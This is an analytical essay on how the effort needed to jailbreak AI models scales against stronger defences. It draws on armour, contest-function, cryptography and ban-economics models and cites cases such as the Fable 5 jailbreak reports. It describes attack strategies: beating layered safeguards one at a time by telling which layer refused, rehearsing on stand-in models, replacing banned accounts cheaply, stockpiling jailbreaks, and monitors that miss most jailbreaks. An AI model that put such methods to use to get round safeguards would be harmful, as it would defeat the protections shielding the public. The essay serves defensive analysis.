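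Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks had been "bypassed within days". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, Anthropic objected to recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak. The US government, the UK institute, private companies and Anthropic's own staff had tested the model for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of that group's work.

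Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. A determined person may find a minor jailbreak in an afternoon for a model that resists universal ones for months, so a time to "first jailbreak" means little unless we know which kind it was.

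According to Anthropic, the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, so it classed the technique as minor.

Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but at least one outsider agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the government's report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid. She told The Atlantic that the behaviour was "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026).

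Pliny's claim is a separate matter, although 0DIN, which offers a jailbreak scanner, named it as the cause of the government's order. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Getting a model to drop a refusal in conversation is easier than also getting past a separate classifier.

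0DIN had also run its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three Claude models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, and expected to find more on Fable 5 because the shutdown had cut its testing short. The nearly twelvefold drop from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 shows how many fewer known jailbreaks an attacker can copy, but it doesn't measure how many hours a new one would take to develop.

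Anthropic's draft severity scale first rates how much a technique lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, and scoring stops if it adds nothing. The Amazon technique would probably stop at this step, judging by Anthropic's account of what other models could do. A universal jailbreak would pass it and also score highly for breadth.

The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. If the technique had worked nearly every time before, its success rate fell about a hundredfold in under three weeks. An attacker who knew only that technique would have to find another, but the change might have little effect on attackers already looking for a different one.

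## Why does thicker armour demand proportionally more firepower?

In the thread under *Nostalgebraist's new essay on… many things*, a reader objected to Kirchner's claim by pointing out that a tank with plating 2¹⁰ (1,024) times stronger would call for an attack 2¹⁰ times stronger. In practice the attacker would look for an easier way to disable the tank than using a bigger gun, but the reader doubted that this would make the increase in effort logarithmic. Kirchner partly conceded the objection, replying that his rule "definitely doesn't apply in that situation in full generality".

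If doubling the armour's strength doubles the energy needed to pierce it, ten doublings take 1,024 times the energy of the original shot. They would take only 11 times that energy if each doubling added just the amount the original shot carried.

### What a shell has to overcome

Engineers have had formulas for this since the first armoured warships. NavWeaps, a website about naval weapons, reproduces a collection of them by Nathan Okun. For a given shell, most have the form

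T = constant × (energy)ᵏ

where T is the thickest plate the shell can pierce, and its energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. The exponent k usually lies between 0.5 and 1.

At one end of that range, Okun explains, each layer of metal resists only when the shell reaches it, as water resists a swimmer, so k is 1 and the energy needed grows in proportion to thickness. At the other end, the whole plate resists from the first instant, as when the shell punches a plug of metal out of the back, so k is 0.5 and the energy grows as the square of thickness. The French de Marre formula of about 1890, for nickel steel, has k = 0.714, so the energy grows as thickness to the power 1.4.

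Tank Archives' *Penetration Equations* (2014) gives figures for two Soviet anti-tank guns that fired the same 1.43 kg, 45 mm shell. At 760 metres per second, the shell has 413 kilojoules of kinetic energy and pierces 57 mm of armour, according to Soviet tables. At 870 metres per second, it has 541 kilojoules, or 31% more. De Marre's formula predicts that the faster shell pierces 21% more armour, or 69 mm, which matches the tables. They may agree partly because Soviet engineers used such formulas themselves.

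The table extends the calculation to thicker plates. The last column shows the logarithmic law, with one extra shot's worth of energy per doubling.

| Plate thickness | Energy, k = 1 | Energy, de Marre | Energy, k = 0.5 | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 7 times | 16 times | 3 times |
| 8 times | 8 times | 18 times | 64 times | 4 times |
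| 1,024 times | 1,024 times | 16,384 times | about 1 million times | 11 times |

The bottom row is only arithmetic, since it would make the 57 mm plate 58 metres thick. Okun warns that a single exponent is accurate only over a narrow range of thickness, because thin plates dent and tear while thick ones have to be bored through. But for thin and thick plates alike, the energy needed to penetrate them grows as a power of thickness, and usually faster than thickness.

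### Finding a way through and going round

Stronger armour increases the energy that every shell must carry, whereas a stronger safeguard mostly increases the effort of finding the first jailbreak. An engineer can calculate in advance how much energy a plate will absorb, so there is little to search for, but destroying a hundred tanks still takes a hundred shells with that much energy.

Jailbreaking is more like disabling a tank by an easier route than piercing its front plate. Suppose piercing the plate takes 1,024 units of effort and laying a mine under the thinner floor takes five. The attacker will lay the mine, so strengthening the front plate further leaves attacker effort at five units, rather than making it grow logarithmically, until the defender protects the floor.

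Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) discuss the Maginot Line in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*. France built this string of fortifications along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, and cost seems to have been a significant reason. The German plan of 1940 depended on that gap, so a longer line might have helped France where stronger forts would not have.

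Language models have gaps of the same kind, such as the start of the text in FAR.AI's tests of adversarial training. For the logarithmic law to hold there, each improvement in the defence would have to close the easiest remaining route and leave another that took only a fixed amount more effort to find. Nothing guarantees this. The next route might take almost the same effort, or a thousand times as much, or might not exist.

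### "Times stronger" has two meanings

The reader and Kirchner also measured defence differently. The reader measured armour by the force it withstands, so more armour needs proportionally more force almost by definition, whereas Kirchner measured a safeguard by p, the probability that a jailbreak succeeds.

A small increase in armour thickness can greatly reduce p, the probability that a shot gets through. Suppose the speed needed to pierce a given plate varies from shot to shot, with an illustrative standard deviation of 23 metres per second. The Soviet shell at 760 metres per second then pierces 57 mm of armour half the time. To make that 1,024 times less likely, the defender needs a plate that takes an average of 836 metres per second to pierce. By de Marre's formula, that plate is about 65 mm thick.

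The defender has therefore cut p by a factor of 1,024 with only 15% more steel. An attacker who keeps firing the old gun needs 2,048 shots on average, following the inverse law for blind sampling. One who builds a gun with 21% more energy is back to an even chance on each shot. If defence is measured by p, armour seems to confirm Kirchner's aside, since a slight improvement in offence offsets an enormous improvement in defence. But the defender did little extra work too, so a fall in p can make a small increase in defensive effort look exponential.

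### Ratio or difference?

Economists have formulas that keep effort and success apart. A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning from the effort both sides put in. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of them. Write A for the attacker's effort, D for the defender's, and P for the attacker's chance of winning the whole contest. In the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock had introduced,

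P = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Dᵐ)

and in the difference form,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(s(D − A)))

The constants m and s set how sharply an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. The table applies both the ratio and difference forms to the same efforts, with m = 1 and s = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's examples. The attacker starts with 50 units against the defender's 100, which gives a 33% chance of winning in the ratio form and 12% in the difference form.

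| Defender's effort | Ratio: chance if attacker stays at 50 | Ratio: effort to get back to 33% | Difference: chance if attacker stays at 50 | Difference: effort to get back to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 50 | 12% | 50 |
| 200 | 20% | 100 | 0.25% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 500 | practically zero | 950 |
| 102,400 | 0.05% | 51,200 | practically zero | 102,350 |

In the ratio form, an attacker who wants to keep the same chance of success must multiply effort by the same factor as the defender. In the difference form, the chance depends only on the gap between their efforts, so the attacker must add as many units as the defender added. In either form, a logarithmic increase in the attacker's effort can't offset a 1,024-fold increase in the defender's.

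The forms differ in how effort relates to the odds of success. In the ratio form, the odds are (A/D)ᵐ, the same power law as FAR.AI's straight lines, with m in place of the slope a. In the difference form, the odds are e^(s(A − D)), so the attacker offsets each tenfold cut in the odds by adding 2.3/s units of effort, or about 58 when s is 0.04, which is Kirchner's law. But the defender also spent only 58 units on each cut, so the attacker has no advantage.

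The aside would describe a real advantage for offence if the defender had to multiply its effort to cut the attacker's odds tenfold, while the attacker could offset each cut by adding a fixed amount of effort. The odds would then be something like e^(sA)/Dᵐ, a mixture of the two forms. Hirshleifer's forms treat both sides alike, and showing that jailbreaks follow the mixture would require measuring defenders' effort as well as attackers'.

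Armour fits the ratio form with a very large m. A value of about 40 reproduces the 65 mm plate example, and offsetting each tenfold cut in the odds then takes only about 6% more energy. As m grows without limit, the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer notes that this is the assumption in Lanchester's classic equations of combat.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles on open ground with full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts with hiding places, poor information and tired victors. A side that makes no effort is certain to lose under the ratio form, but keeps a small chance under the difference form, 1.8% against a defender whose effort is 100. Jailbreaks somewhat resemble the difference form in this respect, because a plain request with no disguise occasionally works, but the best measurements of automated attacks fit the ratio form. Theory can't settle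 the choice. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's survey of the foundations of contest functions gives four ways to derive the ratio form, but these don't show that it holds for any particular contest.

The choice between the difference and ratio forms also matters for deterrence. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference form, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side does best by spending about 66, and the second does best by spending nothing and accepting a 6.7% chance of winning. In the ratio form, the second side would always spend something. If jailbreaking resembles the difference form, a determined defender could persuade less motivated attackers to give up rather than just try less hard.

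### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe used contest functions to ask what happens when both sides increase their investment. One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developer doesn't. A program has N flaws, and each side finds a random selection, one flaw per unit of effort. If neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is

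A × (N − D)/N

because the attacker finds A flaws and the defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of them. With ten flaws, the numbers are:

| Defender's effort | Flaws the defender misses | Attacker's effort for one expected zero-day | Zero-days if both spend the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible | 0 |

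When both sides spend equally, more spending helps the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. At first the two sides tend to find different flaws, but the defender eventually leaves none for the attacker to find. The third column follows the inverse law, with the attacker's effort doubling each time the share of missed flaws halves, until no amount of effort is enough.

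The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that relaxing the second assumption favours the defender, because sides with similar tools find the same flaws.

Recent work on Firefox is a partial test. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mozilla fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in one release of the browser after a search with Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Bobby Holley of Mozilla, quoted in a blog post by Nick R.J., argues that attackers have benefited from bugs that people could find only through months of costly work, and that this advantage shrinks once machines make every discovery cheap. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology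 favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

The 271 fixes don't show how many flaws remain. The jump from 22 suggests that the first search was far from complete. Only an even stronger search that found almost nothing would be good evidence that Firefox was near the bottom of the table.

Jailbreaks may never reach that point. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result holds only if full protection at any one point defeats an attack there, and if the defender can eventually fully protect every point. A software patch usually meets the first condition, but safety training often doesn't. Redwood's classifiers, for example, failed on new examples of the same kind of attack they had been trained on. The second condition is also doubtful, because a language model has far too many possible inputs to check one by one, so a defender would have to block whole families of attack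 at once.

Without full coverage, the attacker can keep gaining as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If interceptors work 90% of the time and every missile that gets past them hits, a hundred missiles against a hundred interceptors produce ten hits on average, and two hundred against two hundred produce twenty.

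### One more bit

Cryptography is the clearest case of an exponent that favours the defender. An encryption key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker who can only guess tries half of them on average before finding the right one. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost nothing to the owner's work. The times below are for a billion guesses per second.

| Key length | Average time to guess it |
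|---|---|
| 40 bits | 9 minutes |
| 60 bits | 18 years |
| 80 bits | 19 million years |

Nautilus' *The Cost of Cryptography* explains that perfect secrecy needs a key as long as the message, so an encrypted film would need a film-length key. Practical systems use short keys and accept a tiny probability, p, that an attacker with limited computing power will break them. Cryptographers can rely on a small p because, as far as anyone knows, attackers have no method much better than the guessing that defines p.

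That is an assumption about each cipher, and researchers test it by attacking weakened versions. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* discusses an AI-found attack on a version of the standard cipher AES that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full version. No serious attack has broken the full version since it became a standard in 2001.

Geoffrey Irving's *Exponentially harder isn't hard enough yet* suggests that attackers may also need to do exponentially more work than defenders outside cryptography, such as when they deceive voters or overcharge shoppers. Defenders may not be intelligent enough yet to make that work prohibitive. Irving called this "a hopeful thought", and it is the opposite of Kirchner's view.

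The table shows why the idea is hard to refute. A 40-bit key is on the same exponential curve as an 80-bit key, yet it can be broken in nine minutes. Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, whose red team has never failed to jailbreak a model, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. That record is consistent both with a defence early on an exponential curve and with one where attacker effort grows only logarithmically.

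### Armour, lock or maze?

What the attacker lacks, and what a failed attempt reveals, largely determine which comparison fits a given safeguard.

| | Armour | Lock with a secret key | Maze with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker lacks | Force | The key | The route |
| What a failure reveals | Roughly how much more force it takes | Only that this key is wrong | Which way to go next |
| What a stronger defence does to effort | Multiplies it, for every use | Multiplies it, for the first use | Adds to it, for the first use |

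A safeguard is more like armour when the attacker has to supply something hard to obtain each time. For example, if a model never learned some dangerous material, a clever prompt can't extract it, so the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge for each new problem.

A jailbreak defence is more like a lock than armour when few inputs work and all failures look alike. Cryptosmith's *The Strong Password Dilemma* points out that most password systems don't distinguish a mistyped password from a mistyped user name. The owner of a leaked password can replace it immediately, but a developer who learns of a jailbreak has to change the model or its filters without blocking too many harmless requests.

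If small changes can bring an attacker steadily closer to success, visible scores, half-complete answers and refusals that name the offending phrase all help the attacker find those changes. Removing these hints makes a system harder to use. According to Cryptosmith, password systems break six of eight standard rules of good interface design, and a chatbot that refused without explanation would similarly frustrate people whose harmless questions it refused by mistake.

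## What happens when every attempt carries a risk or must pass several safeguards?

An attacker can tolerate a low success probability p as long as failed attempts have no consequences. If an AI company bans accounts that keep sending harmful requests, the same p gives much more protection.

### Success or a ban, whichever comes first

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to a ban with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. Write s for the chance that success comes before a ban. The attacker either succeeds at once or, if neither thing happens, is back where they started, so

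s = p + (1 − p − q) × s

which gives s = p/(p + q). The table uses a q of 1%.

| p | Chance of success before a ban | Average number of accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 101 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,001 |

A patient attacker whose chance of success per attempt (p) is one in 10,000 eventually succeeds if there are no bans, but fails 99 times in 100 if bans are enforced and the attacker has only one account. When the chance of detection per attempt (q) is much larger than p, the attacker's overall chance of success depends almost entirely on the ratio between them, so doubling q lowers it as much as halving p.

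A constant q is a simplification. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations as a reason for a ban, which suggests that the first few failures may carry little risk. If a company flags every failure and bans an account at its tenth flagged attempt, each account allows ten attempts. If p is one in 10,000, each account has a 0.1% chance of success.

Bans are less effective against an attacker who learns from failures. In the earlier illustration of the logarithmic law, a jailbreak with a p of one in a million took 300 attempts. At a q of 1%, those attempts would lead to about three bans. The attacker would lose three accounts but keep what they had learned and continue with a fourth.

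### What a new account costs

If an attempt costs c₀ and a replacement account costs K, an attacker who samples blindly makes 1/p attempts on average and loses q/p accounts. The average total is

(c₀ + qK)/p

The inverse law still holds here, but each attempt costs more. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) proposed a similar formula for attacks on image filters. They multiply the total number of queries by a small base cost, multiply the number of flagged queries by a much larger cost, and add the two. They found that the filter flagged at least half of the queries in the attacks they examined. Researchers had previously compared these attacks by total number of queries.

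Accounts can be very cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of the text-message verification that a fake account needs as $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. It gives no price for AI services, but the figures show how much the cost of replacing lost accounts can vary. If p is one in 10,000, q is 1% and each attempt costs one cent, the attacker spends $100 on attempts and loses 100 accounts, which adds $26 at the American price and $493 at the Japanese one.

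The Cambridge researchers attribute Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules. AI companies can require photo identification themselves. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company is introducing identity checks for a few uses, and these checks require a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie.

Middlemen weaken these checks. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a report by the think tank ChinaTalk that developers in China can buy access to Claude for as little as 10% of the usual price. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI also said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that Anthropic has blocked accounts based in China, yet everyone he knows there has one. He would require a minimum deposit, which makes it expensive to go through many accounts but doesn't force anyone to prove their identity.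 If an attacker lost a $100 deposit with each ban, the 100 accounts in the example would cost $10,000.

A ban can also be counted as extra time an attacker needs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. When one of its testers would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds hours to their recorded time. It doesn't impose the ban, because testers would then spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be erratic. A separate team measures how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

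Nobody outside the companies can estimate q from published figures. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and there is no count of jailbreak attempts to divide them by. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

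### Many failures are easy to notice

An attacker who needs thousands of attempts to succeed will fail thousands of times first. Even if a classifier is too unreliable to justify a ban over one message, a pattern of flags can be convincing. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of an ordinary user's messages, at random. Only about one ordinary user in 25,000 will get ten or more flags in 200 messages, while an attacker who triggers the classifier half the time will get ten after about 20 messages.

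In practice, false alarms are concentrated among people whose work repeatedly triggers the filters. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classified the question as biology and switched him to a weaker model. A brewer asking similar questions could be flagged ten times in a morning.

The success of an automated attack could depend heavily on whether accounts are monitored. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that found a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries, at a cost of $330. Against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, the attack took 800,000 queries and cost $210. The institute ran both attacks on accounts exempt from bans, and it writes that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on standard accounts.

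If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the attacker lost an account after every tenth flag, the attack would have needed 33,000 accounts. At the American price for a text-message verification, the accounts would cost about $8,600, or 26 times as much as the queries. At the Japanese price, they would cost about $163,000. Thousands of new accounts sending similar text would also be easy to notice, which is why UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all traffic instead of judging each exchange separately. Anthropic and OpenAI have added defences against this attack.

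Monitoring helps only if it detects jailbreak attempts. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a test monitor that added up signs of harm over a conversation missed nearly nine in ten successful jailbreaks and flagged more than one in seven harmless conversations.

Attackers can also practise on a similar model that they run themselves, where nobody sees their failures, and try only promising attacks on the real system. Suppose practice raises the chance of success per attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 20. With a q of 1%, the chance of succeeding before a ban rises from 1% to 83%.

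How well an attack practiced on one system works on another depends on how similar the two systems are. In *STACK*, presented at the AI conference AAAI-26, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) developed an attack using a stand-in set of safeguards, then succeeded on 33% of harmful requests against the real target. Gleave said that attacks developed on open models now carry over less well to commercial ones because companies' training methods have diverged.

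### Several safeguards in a row

Developers also combine safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, so that a harmful request must pass all of them. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) analyzes the effect of such layers in computer networks, such as passwords, firewalls and virus scanners. If each of n layers independently lets an attack through with probability p, the attack passes all of them with probability pⁿ, and the attacker needs 1/pⁿ attempts on average.

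With several safeguards, the attacker's work grows exponentially while the defender adds only one layer at a time, which is the reverse of Kirchner's aside. The inconvenience to ordinary users also grows slowly. For example, five layers that each block 1% of harmless requests block 4.9% of them in total.

Lohn then considers an attacker who learns. Once they get past a layer, they know how to do it again, so they can concentrate on the next. On average, they fail (1 − p)/p times at each layer, or n(1 − p)/p times in all. The table shows the number of attempts, including the final success, when each layer lets through one attack in ten.

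| Layers | Chance of passing all of them | Attempts, if the attacker learns nothing | Attempts, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 55 |

The last column shows Kirchner's law. Each new layer cuts the chance of random success tenfold but adds only nine attempts. The arithmetic is the same as for the lock that displays how many switches are in the right position.

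Against such an attacker, the number of attempts needed depends on how the defender reduces the chance of random success. Three layers take 28 attempts to get through. Adding a fourth raises that to 37, while strengthening one of the existing three so that it lets through one attack in 100 raises it to 118, even though both changes reduce the chance of random success to one in 10,000. A single layer that let through one attack in 10,000 would take 10,000 attempts, because the attacker would have no intermediate success to build on.

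An attacker can work through the layers one at a time only if they can tell which one stopped them. McKenzie and colleagues found that, against their strongest set of safeguards, an ordinary attack succeeded on none of the most dangerous requests, while an attack that dealt with the layers separately succeeded on 71%. They advise developers to make all refusals look alike, so that a blocked attacker can't tell how far the request got.

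### Layers that fail together

Lohn's formula, 1/pⁿ, also requires the layers to fail independently. Suppose three layers each let through one attack in ten, but 2% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share. The chance of passing all three is then about one in 50 instead of one in 1,000. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly change that chance.

Layers built on the same model, or trained on the same examples, are likely to share weaknesses. Gleave warned that, less obviously, several classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity can also fail together, because they all depend on that activity. If he could have only one safeguard, he would have the model reason before answering and monitor the whole transcript, including the reasoning. In his experience, it is very hard to stop a jailbroken model from mentioning in its reasoning the harmful thing it is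 about to do. The monitor can therefore still catch an attack that has jailbroken the model.

Detection can restore defenders' exponential advantage even against an attacker who learns. Lohn assumes that when defenders catch an intruder, they see from their records which layers failed and repair them all, so the attacker has to start over. In his example with 15 layers, each layer takes 20 attempts to break on average, and every attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. He puts the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through at less than 5%.

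That figure is much too low, because it treats every attacker as needing exactly the average number of attempts, when some will need fewer. An attacker has about a 51% chance of passing a single layer undetected and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing all 15. Among 100,000 attackers, between four and five would get through on average, and the chance of at least one doing so is about 99%. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, because each extra layer roughly halves every attacker's chance, and 22 layers would bring the chance of anyone getting through below 5%.

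### Jailbreaks that expire

A developer can also repair a safeguard after a jailbreak has worked. The attacker then has to repeat a search that they would otherwise have done only once.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. They assume that a novice can use only a few answers a day (three in their example) because acting on them takes up the rest of the day. A plan that needs 90 answers would then take 30 days even without safeguards. In their notation, r requests take r/Q days, where Q is the number of useful requests per day, and evading the safeguards adds E(r) days.

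Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 40 hours to find, and the attacker works eight hours a day.

| What happens to the jailbreak | Hours of searching | Length of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps working | 40 | 35 days |
| It fails every day, and a variation takes 2 hours | 98 | 42 days |
| It fails every day, and the attacker must start afresh | 1,200 | 180 days |

Someone willing to spend two months would finish in the first two cases and give up in the third. So daily repair is powerful only if it blocks a whole family of attacks. To check this, Clymer and colleagues suggest making variations of each jailbreak that testers find, giving the variations to different testers, and seeing how far each one gets.

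A developer also has to learn of a jailbreak before it can fix it. The hypothetical developer relies on its output classifiers, reports on the internet, and a bounty programme to find jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers and stays private would go undetected. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing and found that, with their example values, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level. A developer that responds within a month would be in time, although they note that this would not hold for harms that take only a few days to carry out.

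### Use it now or save it?

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model of an attacker who knows that a jailbreak will eventually stop working. In this model, waiting can be better than using the jailbreak at once, because a later AI model will be able to do more harm.

The model has two parameters. The half-life h is the number of months after which a jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working. The doubling time τ is the number of months in which AI capabilities double, and each doubling adds the same amount to what a working jailbreak is worth. If an attacker could make $100 with it today, they could make $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using it today, is

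U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is the growth in its value. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The post uses 4.3 months for τ, a figure from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

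| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | none | – | 1.0 times |
| 3 months | about a day | 99% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |

Attackers begin to benefit from saving a jailbreak when jailbreaks have a half-life of about three months. Developers who repair jailbreaks faster than that push attackers to use them immediately, while models are weaker and before attackers have built up a stock. If repair is slow, the attacks the public sees may be weaker than the ones attackers have saved, which would make safeguards look better than they are.

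The result depends on how a jailbreak's value grows. If the value doubled with each doubling of capability, instead of rising by a fixed amount, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once when h is shorter than τ and keep waiting when h is longer. The post calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence of this. It compares jailbreaks to zero-days, which last about five years on average before someone else finds and reports them. A jailbreak almost certainly has a shorter life, since companies replace their models several times in that period.

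### Twenty right answers in a row

A jailbroken model may answer badly. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this by training models to refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, for example in mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with the originals'. Some attacks reduced accuracy very little, but PAIR, the rewording attack that needed relatively little computing power in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. An attack that needs little computing power may therefore not produce a useful answer.

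Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost no less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses in the more capable of the newer models it tested. It applied 28 jailbreaks to Anthropic's models, using five sets of questions that were mainly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and the weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it.

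Stronger safeguards might still have forced attackers to use longer jailbreaks that do more damage to the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks which added more text to the question tended to do more damage. The UK institute's automated attack was the exception. It got past Anthropic's classifiers 92–100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and versions that evaded the classifier more thoroughly did no more harm to the answers.

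Small losses in accuracy add up when a task needs many correct answers. The table is for a hypothetical 20-step task in which the model would get each step right 95% of the time without a jailbreak, and the user can't recognise a mistake.

| Accuracy lost to the jailbreak | Chance that one step is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| 2% | 93% | 24% |
| 7.7% | 88% | 7% |
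| 33.1% | 64% | 0.01% |

Lost accuracy matters much less to a user who can check each answer. With a 7.7% loss, they would need 23 tries on average to complete the 20 steps, compared with 21 without a jailbreak. Someone writing malware can often test the code by running it, but someone following laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out whether they work, so lost accuracy should be more of an obstacle in the laboratory.

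In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, jailbreaks cut Opus 4.6's performance on an agentic task by 40%, which fits the idea that errors build up over many steps. But they advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe, and their advice is supported by the fact that the loss shrinks in the more capable models. Clymer and colleagues' argument has a related weakness. It relies on attackers needing many answers, so it is hard to make when a few would be enough to cause serious harm.

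### Knowledge that the model never learned

Bans, layered safeguards and repairs all restrict access to information the model has learned. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. If the model can't infer the missing facts, no feasible amount of effort will extract them. The last of the four candidate laws describes this case.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run a copy at home. An attacker who does this has no account to lose and no outside classifier to get past, and the developer can't repair that copy. Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

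In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues said it was an open question how well filtering works, because dangerous knowledge often has legitimate uses. They were more pessimistic about "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training, because researchers had shown that attackers could get around it. By 2026, Gleave considered filtering well supported. He told The Cognitive Revolution that independent researchers, the UK institute and a project sponsored by Anthropic had all validated it, and that OpenAI had used it for its open-weight model gpt-oss.

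Filtering is still not standard. Gleave says this is because developers are reluctant to change the most expensive stage of training. Trials could cost less. He estimated that FAR.AI could train a near-copy of one of Nvidia's small Nemotron models for about $100,000, and one with 120 billion parameters for around $2 million.

A model trained on filtered data can still reason about the missing material if an attacker finds it elsewhere and pastes it into the prompt. Filtering also requires developers to separate the subject from ordinary knowledge, which may be possible for parts of biology but is much harder for computer security. Gleave pointed out that writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is not very different from writing an operating system driver.
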